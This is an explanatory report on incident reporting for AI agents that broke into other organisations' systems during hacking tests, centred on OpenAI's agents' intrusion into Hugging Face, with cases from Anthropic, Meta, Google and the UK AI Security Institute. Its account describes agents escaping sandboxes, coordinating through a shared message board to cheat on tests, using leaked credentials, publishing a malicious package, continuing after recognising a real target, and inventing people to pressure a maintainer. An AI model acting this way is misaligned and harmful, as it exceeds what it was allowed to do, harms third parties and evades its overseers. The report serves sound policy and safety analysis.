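# Reporting incidents in which AI agents act against other organisations' systems: what counts as reportable, who decides, and how company accounts are checked

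## What kind of incident is this, and why does ordinary breach reporting fit it badly?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a set of passwords, to take many steps towards a task without a person approving each one. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes agents as able to reason through complex problems, break a goal into parts and act "without continuous human intervention". In 2026, agents run by several AI companies entered other organisations' computer systems without being told to. The most fully documented case is the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. General laws on data breaches and cyberattacks mostly require the organisation that suffered the intrusion to report it. They fit badly when the intruder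 is software run by an identifiable company that holds most of the evidence.

### Hacking tests and sandboxes

Developers, the companies that train these models, test them for hacking ability because a model that can find and exploit software flaws could do so for a criminal. A released model refuses many hacking requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen its traffic for misuse. Both make test results harder to interpret, since a low score might mean that the model cannot break into a machine or only that it declined to try. Testers therefore weaken or remove these safeguards. In its account of tests by outside evaluators, OpenAI reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had disabled the cyber classifiers "to measure underlying capability", and stressed that such conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment. That is true, but it is also a reason for concern, because a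 hacking test may involve a model more capable than any on sale, with fewer restraints than any customer would get.

The sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from the internet and other systems, is supposed to make up for the missing restraints. Complete isolation makes tests less realistic, because real attackers download tools and look things up, so the AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on. Other sandboxes allow limited outside connections. In October 2026, three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary practices for tests of this kind. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend a strict list of permitted connections, with traffic passing through a monitored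 gateway, and advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

### Unintended action against a third party

In a hypothetical case, a developer instructs an agent to recover a hidden file from a practice server inside a sandbox. The sandbox's only opening is a gateway for downloading software, and an engineer has set its filter too loosely. The agent gets through to the internet, finds a password that a freight company employee left in public code, logs in to the company's storage and lists the folders there in search of the file. The company's log shows a valid login from a rented cloud server.

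The agent's task involved breaking into something, but nobody directed it at the freight company. Nor had the freight company agreed to take part, as it would have if it had hired people to test its security by attacking its systems. These two facts make this an unintended action against a third party. OpenAI used a similar idea in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) when it called its models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

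The three US agencies define the idea more exactly. An "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI) is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures". The operator must have set those limits to define the task or to keep humans in charge. According to National Law Review, an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Suppose a stranger had planted text on a web page telling agents to log in to the freight company's system (known as prompt injection). The agencies would then count the login as instructed, so it would probably fall outside their definition, even though the freight company would be no better off.

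### Incident, hazard, near miss and precursor

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has a vocabulary built on harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a chain of events in which at least one AI system, through the way people develop or use it or through a malfunction, "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of at least one of these kinds:

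- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard differs only in that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions as the basis for a common reporting form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Neither the definitions nor the form is binding, and the OECD lets each country choose which incidents and hazards to address.

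Perset and Aranda clarify that harm can come from development, before any release, so a test can produce an incident, and that harm to property includes an organisation's financial and reputational losses. If the freight company pays specialists to trace the login and rebuild its accounts, the event is an AI incident. If the company never notices and loses nothing, whether it is an incident is less clear, because the list of harms does not include unauthorised entry itself. The event might then be only a hazard, unless the agent broke, say, a privacy law by reading the files. The US agencies' definition gives a different result because it depends on what the agent did to its operator's controls, regardless of the freight company's losses.

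The loose filter on the gateway was a hazard before any agent found it. A near miss is an event that could have caused the harm but did not. For example, the agent reaches the login page and tries the password, but the employee changed it the day before. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents, alongside the "harm events" in which damage occurs, and reserve "hazard" for the underlying condition of the system. A law that required developers to report "AI incidents" would therefore cover the failed login under Wei and Heim's definition but not under Perset and Aranda's. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a record of a closed expert meeting in December 2025, calls the two approaches "concern-centered" and "damage-centered".

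Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody has established the ratio for AI agents, and Wei and Heim make the comparison conditional. But if the ratio is similar, a rule that requires reports only after damage will miss most of the incidents from which a developer could have learned that its sandbox leaks.

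A precursor event is an earlier, smaller event that showed the same behaviour or weakness as a later incident. For example, three weeks before the freight login, another agent might have used the same gateway to open a weather site, and an engineer might have noted it and done nothing further. The engineer could not have confidently called it a precursor at the time, because the label depends on what happens later. The same event may also have been a hazard, a near miss or an incident in its own right. The Hugging Face case had a precursor event. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

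### Three kinds of document

People use "report" for documents with different purposes. A confidential report to an authority is meant to let officials warn other possible targets, ask questions and open a case. It can be short and early, and it can contain details that would help an attacker if made public. Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to file a first notice soon after discovering a severe event and to amend it as their inquiry proceeds.

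A public disclosure goes to everyone, usually in words the company has chosen. An investigation's findings come from people who have compared an account with the underlying records, and their value depends on the access those people had. OpenAI's 37-page account of the Hugging Face intrusion appeared on the same day as a 91-page analysis by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

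None of these can replace another. A developer can publish a frank blog post about the freight login without notifying an authority, or file a confidential notice without informing the public or even the freight company. The US agencies also separate the channels. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they advise meeting any legal reporting duty, voluntarily sharing details of control incidents and near misses with two government centres, and telling the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar division by recipient. Descriptions of incidents and near misses would go to governments, other developers and independent experts, while commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models would go only to governments.

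### How breach reporting normally works

In an ordinary breach, the organisation that was broken into makes the report. All 50 US states require companies to notify individuals, and in some cases regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, gives public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident they determine is material to investors. This approach makes sense for the cases legislators had in mind, because the victim knows which data it lost and whom to warn, while the attacker is unknown or hostile and will not report the breach.

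Such duties appear to do some good. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Kesari also found that companies read the rules closely. Where a state exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key.

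The freight company probably has nothing to report under either kind of rule, even if it noticed the login, because the agent saw folder names but no personal data and the cost to the company was small. The developer lost no data and had no intruder. CNA describes this gap in general terms, saying that a company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing "may have no clear obligation" to disclose it without a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a rule specific to its sector. Some newer AI laws, including California's, do place duties on the developer, with their own triggers.

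### When the source is a company with the logs

Wei and Heim distinguish security measures, which protect an AI system from outsiders, from safety measures, which protect outsiders from the AI system. The freight login was a security incident for the freight company and a safety incident for the developer. This distinction explains much of why ordinary breach reporting fits badly, because governments have generally handled the two kinds of incident through separate regulators and reporting channels.

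The victim and the source also have different information to report. The freight company can describe one login with a stolen password. The developer may have the transcript, which records the agent's actions, their results and, where the company keeps it, the agent's written reasoning. Only the transcript could show how the agent left the sandbox and whether it tried other companies first. The remedies differ too. The freight company can protect itself by changing its password. The developer can close the gateway and work on the model, which protects everyone else whose password is exposed in public code, although Wei and Heim caution that unsafe model behaviour is probabilistic and harder to fix than a security flaw.

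A developer may hold the logs without knowing what is in them, because it may run a great many agents at once and no one reads every transcript. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion before OpenAI said anything publicly, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* records that the company tied the attack to its own models after investigating. In a case like the freight login, where the victim sees only a valid password, it could be that neither side ever finds out.

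Developers also have more reason than ordinary breach victims to avoid reporting. The Future Society lists reputational damage, legal liability and regulatory scrutiny as the downsides of disclosing an AI incident. Breach victims face some of these too, which is partly why reporting is compulsory. But a victim mainly reports what somebody else did to it, whereas a developer reports what its own product did to another organisation. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force on AI, gave the official view in October 2026: "If your product does that, you are responsible," as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. A developer's lawyers will read any draft report with that statement in mind. Wei and Heim describe the same tension in older industries, where systems for learning from mistakes and systems for punishing them tend to need opposite designs,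 because people stop volunteering information to an agency that can fine them for it.

The little data on current practice is consistent with this picture but does not prove it. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, compiled 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that 24% of cases came with a full account of the root cause and 12% with the exact model and version. The 70 days include the time companies took to notice the incident, so they are weak evidence that companies were reluctant to disclose it. The data also leave out every case that nobody disclosed.

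Organisations in other industries already report their own incidents. Airlines report certain accidents, hospitals report severe incidents, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers, acting under legal duties, file 90% of the reports in the main US database of problems with medical products. But these reporting duties mostly cover serious events such as deaths, injuries and collisions, which other people are likely to witness, whereas the developer's logs may be the only trace of what an agent did. Reporting duties also work poorly when they are vague. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers, faced with unclear requirements about safety defects, denied that the defects existed or that they were related to safety.

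There are four roles in these incidents. The developer trains the model and in most of these cases was also running it, though an outside evaluator sometimes runs the test. The third party owns the system that the agent entered. The authority receives reports and may be able to demand more, but in the United States this role is still unsettled. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the White House told AI companies in October 2026 that reporting was mandatory, but that its statement gave no means of enforcement. The outside investigator works for none of the others and tries to establish what happened.

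Reporting such an incident raises two questions. The first is which events a developer must report and who decides whether an event qualifies. The second is how anyone outside the company can check its account. The questions are hard to separate because the developer holds the transcripts that would show whether the freight login crossed a reporting threshold, and an investigator would need those same transcripts to check the account.

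## What happened between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, and when could it have been reported?

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI told the public ten days later. Before the intrusion, OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour at least three times, first in late May. Most of what outsiders know about events inside OpenAI comes from the technical report it published on 26 August, which gives times in UTC.

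The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment, where the company trains and tests its models. Some could read web pages through a filtered service, and others had no internet access. OpenAI gave the agents an internal package server so they could install software without going online. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched software from the public internet and kept copies. Many agents logged in with a shared credential. Because the server was connected to both the agents and the internet, any flaw in it might let agents reach the internet.

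### May: notes, other people's accounts and internet access

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, but saved a file on the server in the process. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an informal message board. The shared credential already allowed them to write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw to do this.

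Few people would expect a company to report that one of its agents had left a note on the company's own server. But on 13 May, an agent looking for the same protein file took the earliest action against an outside party in OpenAI's account. Its run did have filtered web access, and it searched Hugging Face using an access token (a string that works like a password) that belonged to a Hugging Face user and was already publicly exposed. This closely resembles the freight company login. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed it at the time.

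The episode may also have been larger than OpenAI first described. In September, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, had found evidence that agents used two Hugging Face accounts, from 13 May, to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He and other researchers thought this looked like probing for a way in, but stressed that they had no evidence of a breach. Two outside experts agreed that the activity was consistent with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity he flagged. If that notice followed his discovery, Hugging Face heard about the activity roughly four months after it happened.

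By 26 May, partly using information from the message board, agents had found a flaw in the package server that let them reach the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI had known since late May, but the evidence shows only that one team knew. OpenAI has not identified the team or described what it did next.

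This was the first point when anyone at OpenAI could have recognised something worth reporting. The US agencies' definition of a control incident, published in October, would probably have covered it, because agents had got round a security measure without being told to. Under the OECD's definitions it looks more like a hazard, since the team had seen no harm to anyone.

The team may not have seen the more serious part. On the same day, other agents working through the filtered web service collected six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository, or file store, on the site. They then set up two small relay programs on Hugging Face's hosting service and used the first to reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion and attributes it to an unrelated research project. It was still a precursor event, because agents that could not find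 a file took credentials that strangers had left exposed and used Hugging Face's services to get around their restrictions.

### 26 June to 7 July: the takeover of the package server

On 11 June, OpenAI began training an experimental model that it wanted to be highly persistent, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The model could use the package server during training, so it could read what earlier agents had left there. OpenAI confirms that it trained the agents behind the July message board while the earlier board and the route to the internet were both open. The events of May were therefore early signs of the July intrusion and may also have helped to cause it. If someone had closed the board in May, the later model would at least have had less opportunity to learn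 from it.

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, used another previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to the package server. They created two administrator accounts, and by 29 June they were running their own commands on the server.

A scan of OpenAI's internal network triggered the alert of 27 June. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. On-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI has not published their reasons, but the scan may have looked like part of the task because the test was meant to involve hacking. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access the evening before.

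Responders discovered the agents' activity a week later. The agents were by then using the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July an alert led responders to an unauthorised account, unauthorised scripts and changed settings. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement that did not rely on the shared credential. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw.

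The notice to JFrog is the only report to an outside organisation that OpenAI describes from before the intrusion. It concerned a product fault and allowed JFrog to work on a repair, but it did not warn Hugging Face, whose users' tokens agents had already been using for weeks. The responders may not have known about the tokens. They had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI acknowledges that the board's existence, and the significance of agents communicating with each other, were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

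Of the three early occasions, this one gave OpenAI the most evidence. Agents in a hacking test had taken control of a server between them and the internet. Responders discovered this eight days after an alert about the same test, and a team had already seen forbidden internet access in May. The only damage the responders knew of was to OpenAI's own equipment, so on those facts a rule that required harm to a third party would still not have applied, though a rule about loss of control over agents might have.

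OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At six minutes past midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again.

### 8 to 13 July: the intrusion

The agents soon had a new message board on the rebuilt server, this time using folder names to hold their messages. They also developed conventions for addressing messages to each other, sharing tools and settling conflicts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, largely to cheat on the test.

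Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them to the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset that an agent had built and uploaded made one of Hugging Face's production machines, which run the live service, expose its settings and passwords. At 16:07 agents ran their first command on a production machine. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level control in more than one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

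OpenAI gives the full extent as follows:

- The agents ran code on 41 production machines that process datasets, and gained complete control of at least one underlying host.
- They obtained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of machines that an organisation manages together, and started a program with high privileges in another.
- They took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging service.
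- They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

Some of the data belonged to Hugging Face's users. Agents downloaded a private 731 MB file connected with CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, from one user's account. They also copied private data into public areas of the site, including some rows from a private dataset and an archive that they had encrypted and split into five parts. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but the change never reached the live product.

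A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, in a version with reduced safeguards. One of its agents repeated the break-in on a different production machine.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack independently. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its estimate of about 17,600 recovered actions. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) dates them from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Daily figures in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze) show 7,677 actions on 11 July, or 44% of the total, and 4,914 on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. The total therefore covers the whole campaign, including preparation on other companies' services, but leaves out any actions Hugging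 Face could not recover. Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach). The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent roughly two and a half of those inside Hugging Face.

### Organization 1 and the Modal customer

The agents took control of another outside organisation's systems before Hugging Face's. A customer of Modal, which rents out cloud computing, had put an application for CyberGym on the open internet. Agents first ran code in it at 08:30 on 9 July, two days before they entered Hugging Face. By that evening they had full control of the customer's container, the isolated compartment in which the application ran. They used it to relay traffic to other services and as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Later they connected it to Hugging Face's private network with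 stolen credentials.

Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", and OpenAI repeats this. That is a fair statement about Modal, but someone else's software had taken over the customer's application and was using it to attack a third company.

"Organization 1" is OpenAI's name for a company that runs a platform for storing software files. On 9 July agents found a login for one of its users in a public archive of leaked text. Until 13 July they used that account to store Hugging Face credentials and data from Hugging Face's systems, as well as programs for further attacks, some of them aimed at OpenAI's own package server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected Organization 1 beyond using this one account.

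These effects were small next to the damage at Hugging Face, and a reporting rule with a high threshold for harm might not cover them, but reporting them would still have been useful. The Organization 1 account held credentials stolen from Hugging Face and later helped reveal who was responsible. If the account's owner or the Modal customer had noticed the activity and reported it on 9 or 10 July, Hugging Face might have had a day's warning. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that either noticed.

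The agents used other people's accounts elsewhere too. In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services as part of the Hugging Face incident. Agents had used one as a relay and another for storage, and had only read from the other two. The first two roughly match the Modal customer and Organization 1, though OpenAI did not say that these were the same cases. OpenAI also mentioned a few more accounts that agents had entered during other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of the services, but did not say whether it would also notify the account holders.

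### 13 to 21 July: how the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort through security data, and a combination of signals flagged the break-in. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its staff first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would normally take.

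Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access by "an autonomous AI agent system" to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The report was early and fairly candid, and Hugging Face published it before knowing the full extent of the damage.

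Hugging Face also did not know who was responsible. It thought the model behind the attack was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open model. Both possibilities imply a human attacker, but the attack actually came from a test at an AI company that had got out of control. On 20 July, public accounts such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an attack from an unknown source.

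OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. With hindsight, this was a missed opportunity. Hugging Face had publicly described an attacker that seemed to be built on security research tools and worked from many short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI was running hacking tests in short-lived sandboxes, and less than two weeks earlier its responders had found that agents in one of those tests had taken over a server. Other companies run similar tests, so the description did not identify OpenAI. But it gave OpenAI good reason to check its own logs, and OpenAI does not describe any such check on 17 or 18 July.

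A new round of attacks on its own systems eventually alerted OpenAI. It was still running ExploitGym on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. At 12:03 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the package server. Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and had taken complete control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. Some of the agents that day used a different unreleased model, which had found keys that the earlier activity had left in the package server's storage. OpenAI describes no alert from the intrusion into Hugging Face, so without this second round the company might have taken longer to learn of its role.

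On 20 July responders searched the files that agents had stored in the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and that its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. The two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same incident.

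This exchange somewhat weakens the idea that only the developer can identify its agents. Hugging Face had OpenAI's server address in its evidence, although OpenAI does not record when Hugging Face found it or whether anyone there had understood what it meant. Each company had part of the information needed to identify the agents, and they compared what they had only because OpenAI wanted some passwords cancelled.

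OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It had blocked ExploitGym completely the day before, but containment took longer. On 25 July it stopped all use and training of the research model. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated the prototype, and on 29 July it shut down one more, newly identified version from the same model family.

### Reuters and the question of delay

A few days after the disclosure, Reuters published an account of the delay, based largely on anonymous sources, which The Straits Times ran as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. It reported that OpenAI did not notice its agents' role until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and called the FBI. According to its sources, OpenAI staff spotted clues in their logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first discussed the hack on or around 20 July. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder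 of Hugging Face, confirmed the timing of that discussion on the record, and also that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July.

An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked her to describe them. OpenAI's own report, a month later, supported the main points. It dated the alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. Reuters dated the agents' attempt to break out to around 9 July, whereas OpenAI recorded internet access from 8 July. OpenAI's customer enquiry of 17 July also came before what Reuters described as the first contact about the hack. Neither difference shortens the delay. Reuters counted at least a week between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation, and by OpenAI's own dates nearly eight weeks passed between the internal sighting in May and the link in July.

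A single source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of the models. Reuters could not establish whether this was related to the July attack, and OpenAI did not address the claim directly in its technical report.

OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for. The alert of 27 June also shows that detection alone would not have been enough, because someone still had to decide that the activity was serious.

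The table lists each point when somebody knew enough to report or start asking questions, whether or not any law required it. It leaves out the use of a Hugging Face token on 13 May because nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed it at the time.

| Date (2026) | What was known | Who knew it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI has described no response |
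| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the internal network and using the package server as a message board | OpenAI's responders and on-call staff | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the package server | OpenAI's incident responders; leaders were unaware of the message board's significance | Rebuilt the server, told JFrog about the flaw and resumed tests |
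| 13–16 July | An autonomous agent system had entered Hugging Face's production systems; its source was unknown | Hugging Face | Cut off access, told law enforcement and disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public description of the attack | OpenAI | Asked, as a customer, about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents in a hacking test were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI's incident responders | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |
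| 20–21 July | Credentials, a server address and an account matched in the two investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked the test and disclosed its role the next day |

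## Which other cases does a reporting rule have to deal with?

The Hugging Face intrusion was unusual because the victim caught the intruder and told the public. Other organisations whose systems agents entered in 2026 noticed nothing, or noticed something odd without knowing that an AI company was behind it. The other cases also include a test that a government body ran, a website that anyone can edit, and several failed attempts. Anyone drafting a reporting rule has to decide which of these cases it covers and who must report them.

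### Anthropic's three cases, and a fourth

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face, its competitor Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. They used an environment from Irregular, a contractor that builds security tests for AI developers and helps run them. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

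Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address, and the agents attacked the real company. They took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but carried on. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company had no connection with the test.

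In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic counts this as one affected organisation. It notified PyPI, but did not say who owned the other 14 systems or whether it had contacted the owners. A duty to notify affected third parties would need to specify whether it covers those owners. The agent had also never selected the security company as a target and had no information that it existed, so a rule about "attacks on" a third party might not cover the case.

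The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic acted quickly once it discovered the incidents, but at least one organisation had been broken into around three to four months before Anthropic first tried to tell it. Anthropic says it began looking because of OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report, Anthropic might have kept running the same tests, unless the authority had passed on a warning.

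Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software and setup around the model. This fairly describes how the agents reached the internet, since the connection was open and they did not have to break out. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept going after it had recognised a real system. If a reporting rule covered only misbehaviour by the model, the company's own diagnosis could determine whether it had to report.

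In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the company admitted its original scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic had good reason to get the count right in July, because it was publishing the number and encouraging other developers to do similar reviews. The miss suggests that first reports will often be incomplete even when companies try to be open, which supports Wei and Heim's proposal that companies file early and amend later.

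### One contractor, four developers

After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned, sensibly at the time, that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". More cases soon followed, several of them from Irregular's tests.

The first of these cases involved OpenAI's models. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular of its findings, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident, which OpenAI made public on 4 August. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. One of them attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target, and it found and used credentials for the site. Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was continuing. OpenAI did not say when the run took place, so outsiders cannot work out how long it took for the site's owner to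 hear about it.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that this closely resembles Anthropic's case. The two cases may involve the same website, since both developers were using Irregular's tests and neither named the site. If so, an authority that simply added up developers' reports would count one victim twice.

Meta's case became public through the press. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed it in August, after the news site The Information had written about it. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta said Irregular had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in a third-party service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta has not named the company or explained what changed. An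 outsider would most want to know what changed, because an agent that alters a system can cause more trouble than one that only reads from it.

Google's models entered the systems of three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google confirmed this in September, so the public learned of it three to five months after the event. Tom's Guide groups the case with Meta's and Anthropic's as the result of a misconfigured environment left connected to the internet.

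These tests account for up to eight organisations: three in Anthropic's July disclosure, three in Google's, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. Irregular, the contractor, was the only company involved in all of them. A rule addressed to developers would have produced four reports at different times, and an official reading the first might not have realised that others were coming. A duty on the contractor could have produced one report covering every developer. That report would not have come in April or May, because according to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until the July review, but the duty might have revealed the later cases sooner.

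### When a public body runs the test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its hacking exercises acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs with seven models. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code. Other actions included sending harmful files to strangers and leaving public messages offering to collaborate with other agents.

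Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Neither rate is a good estimate for ordinary use, because AISI ran the tests with the misuse filters off and the internet open. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

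AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, before publishing its account of the incident, and told OpenAI on 3 August. The account was public by 4 August, a week after the alert and ten days after the exercise began. While the agent was still running, someone outside the institute publicly challenged the malicious code. Nothing on the project's page indicated that a British government institute was operating the user account behind the code.

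In this case, the developers were not running their own models. AISI detected the activity six days before OpenAI heard what GPT-5.6 Sol had done, so a reporting period that began when OpenAI found out would have begun late. Requiring the agent's operator to report would avoid this problem, but here it would have required one public body to report to another.

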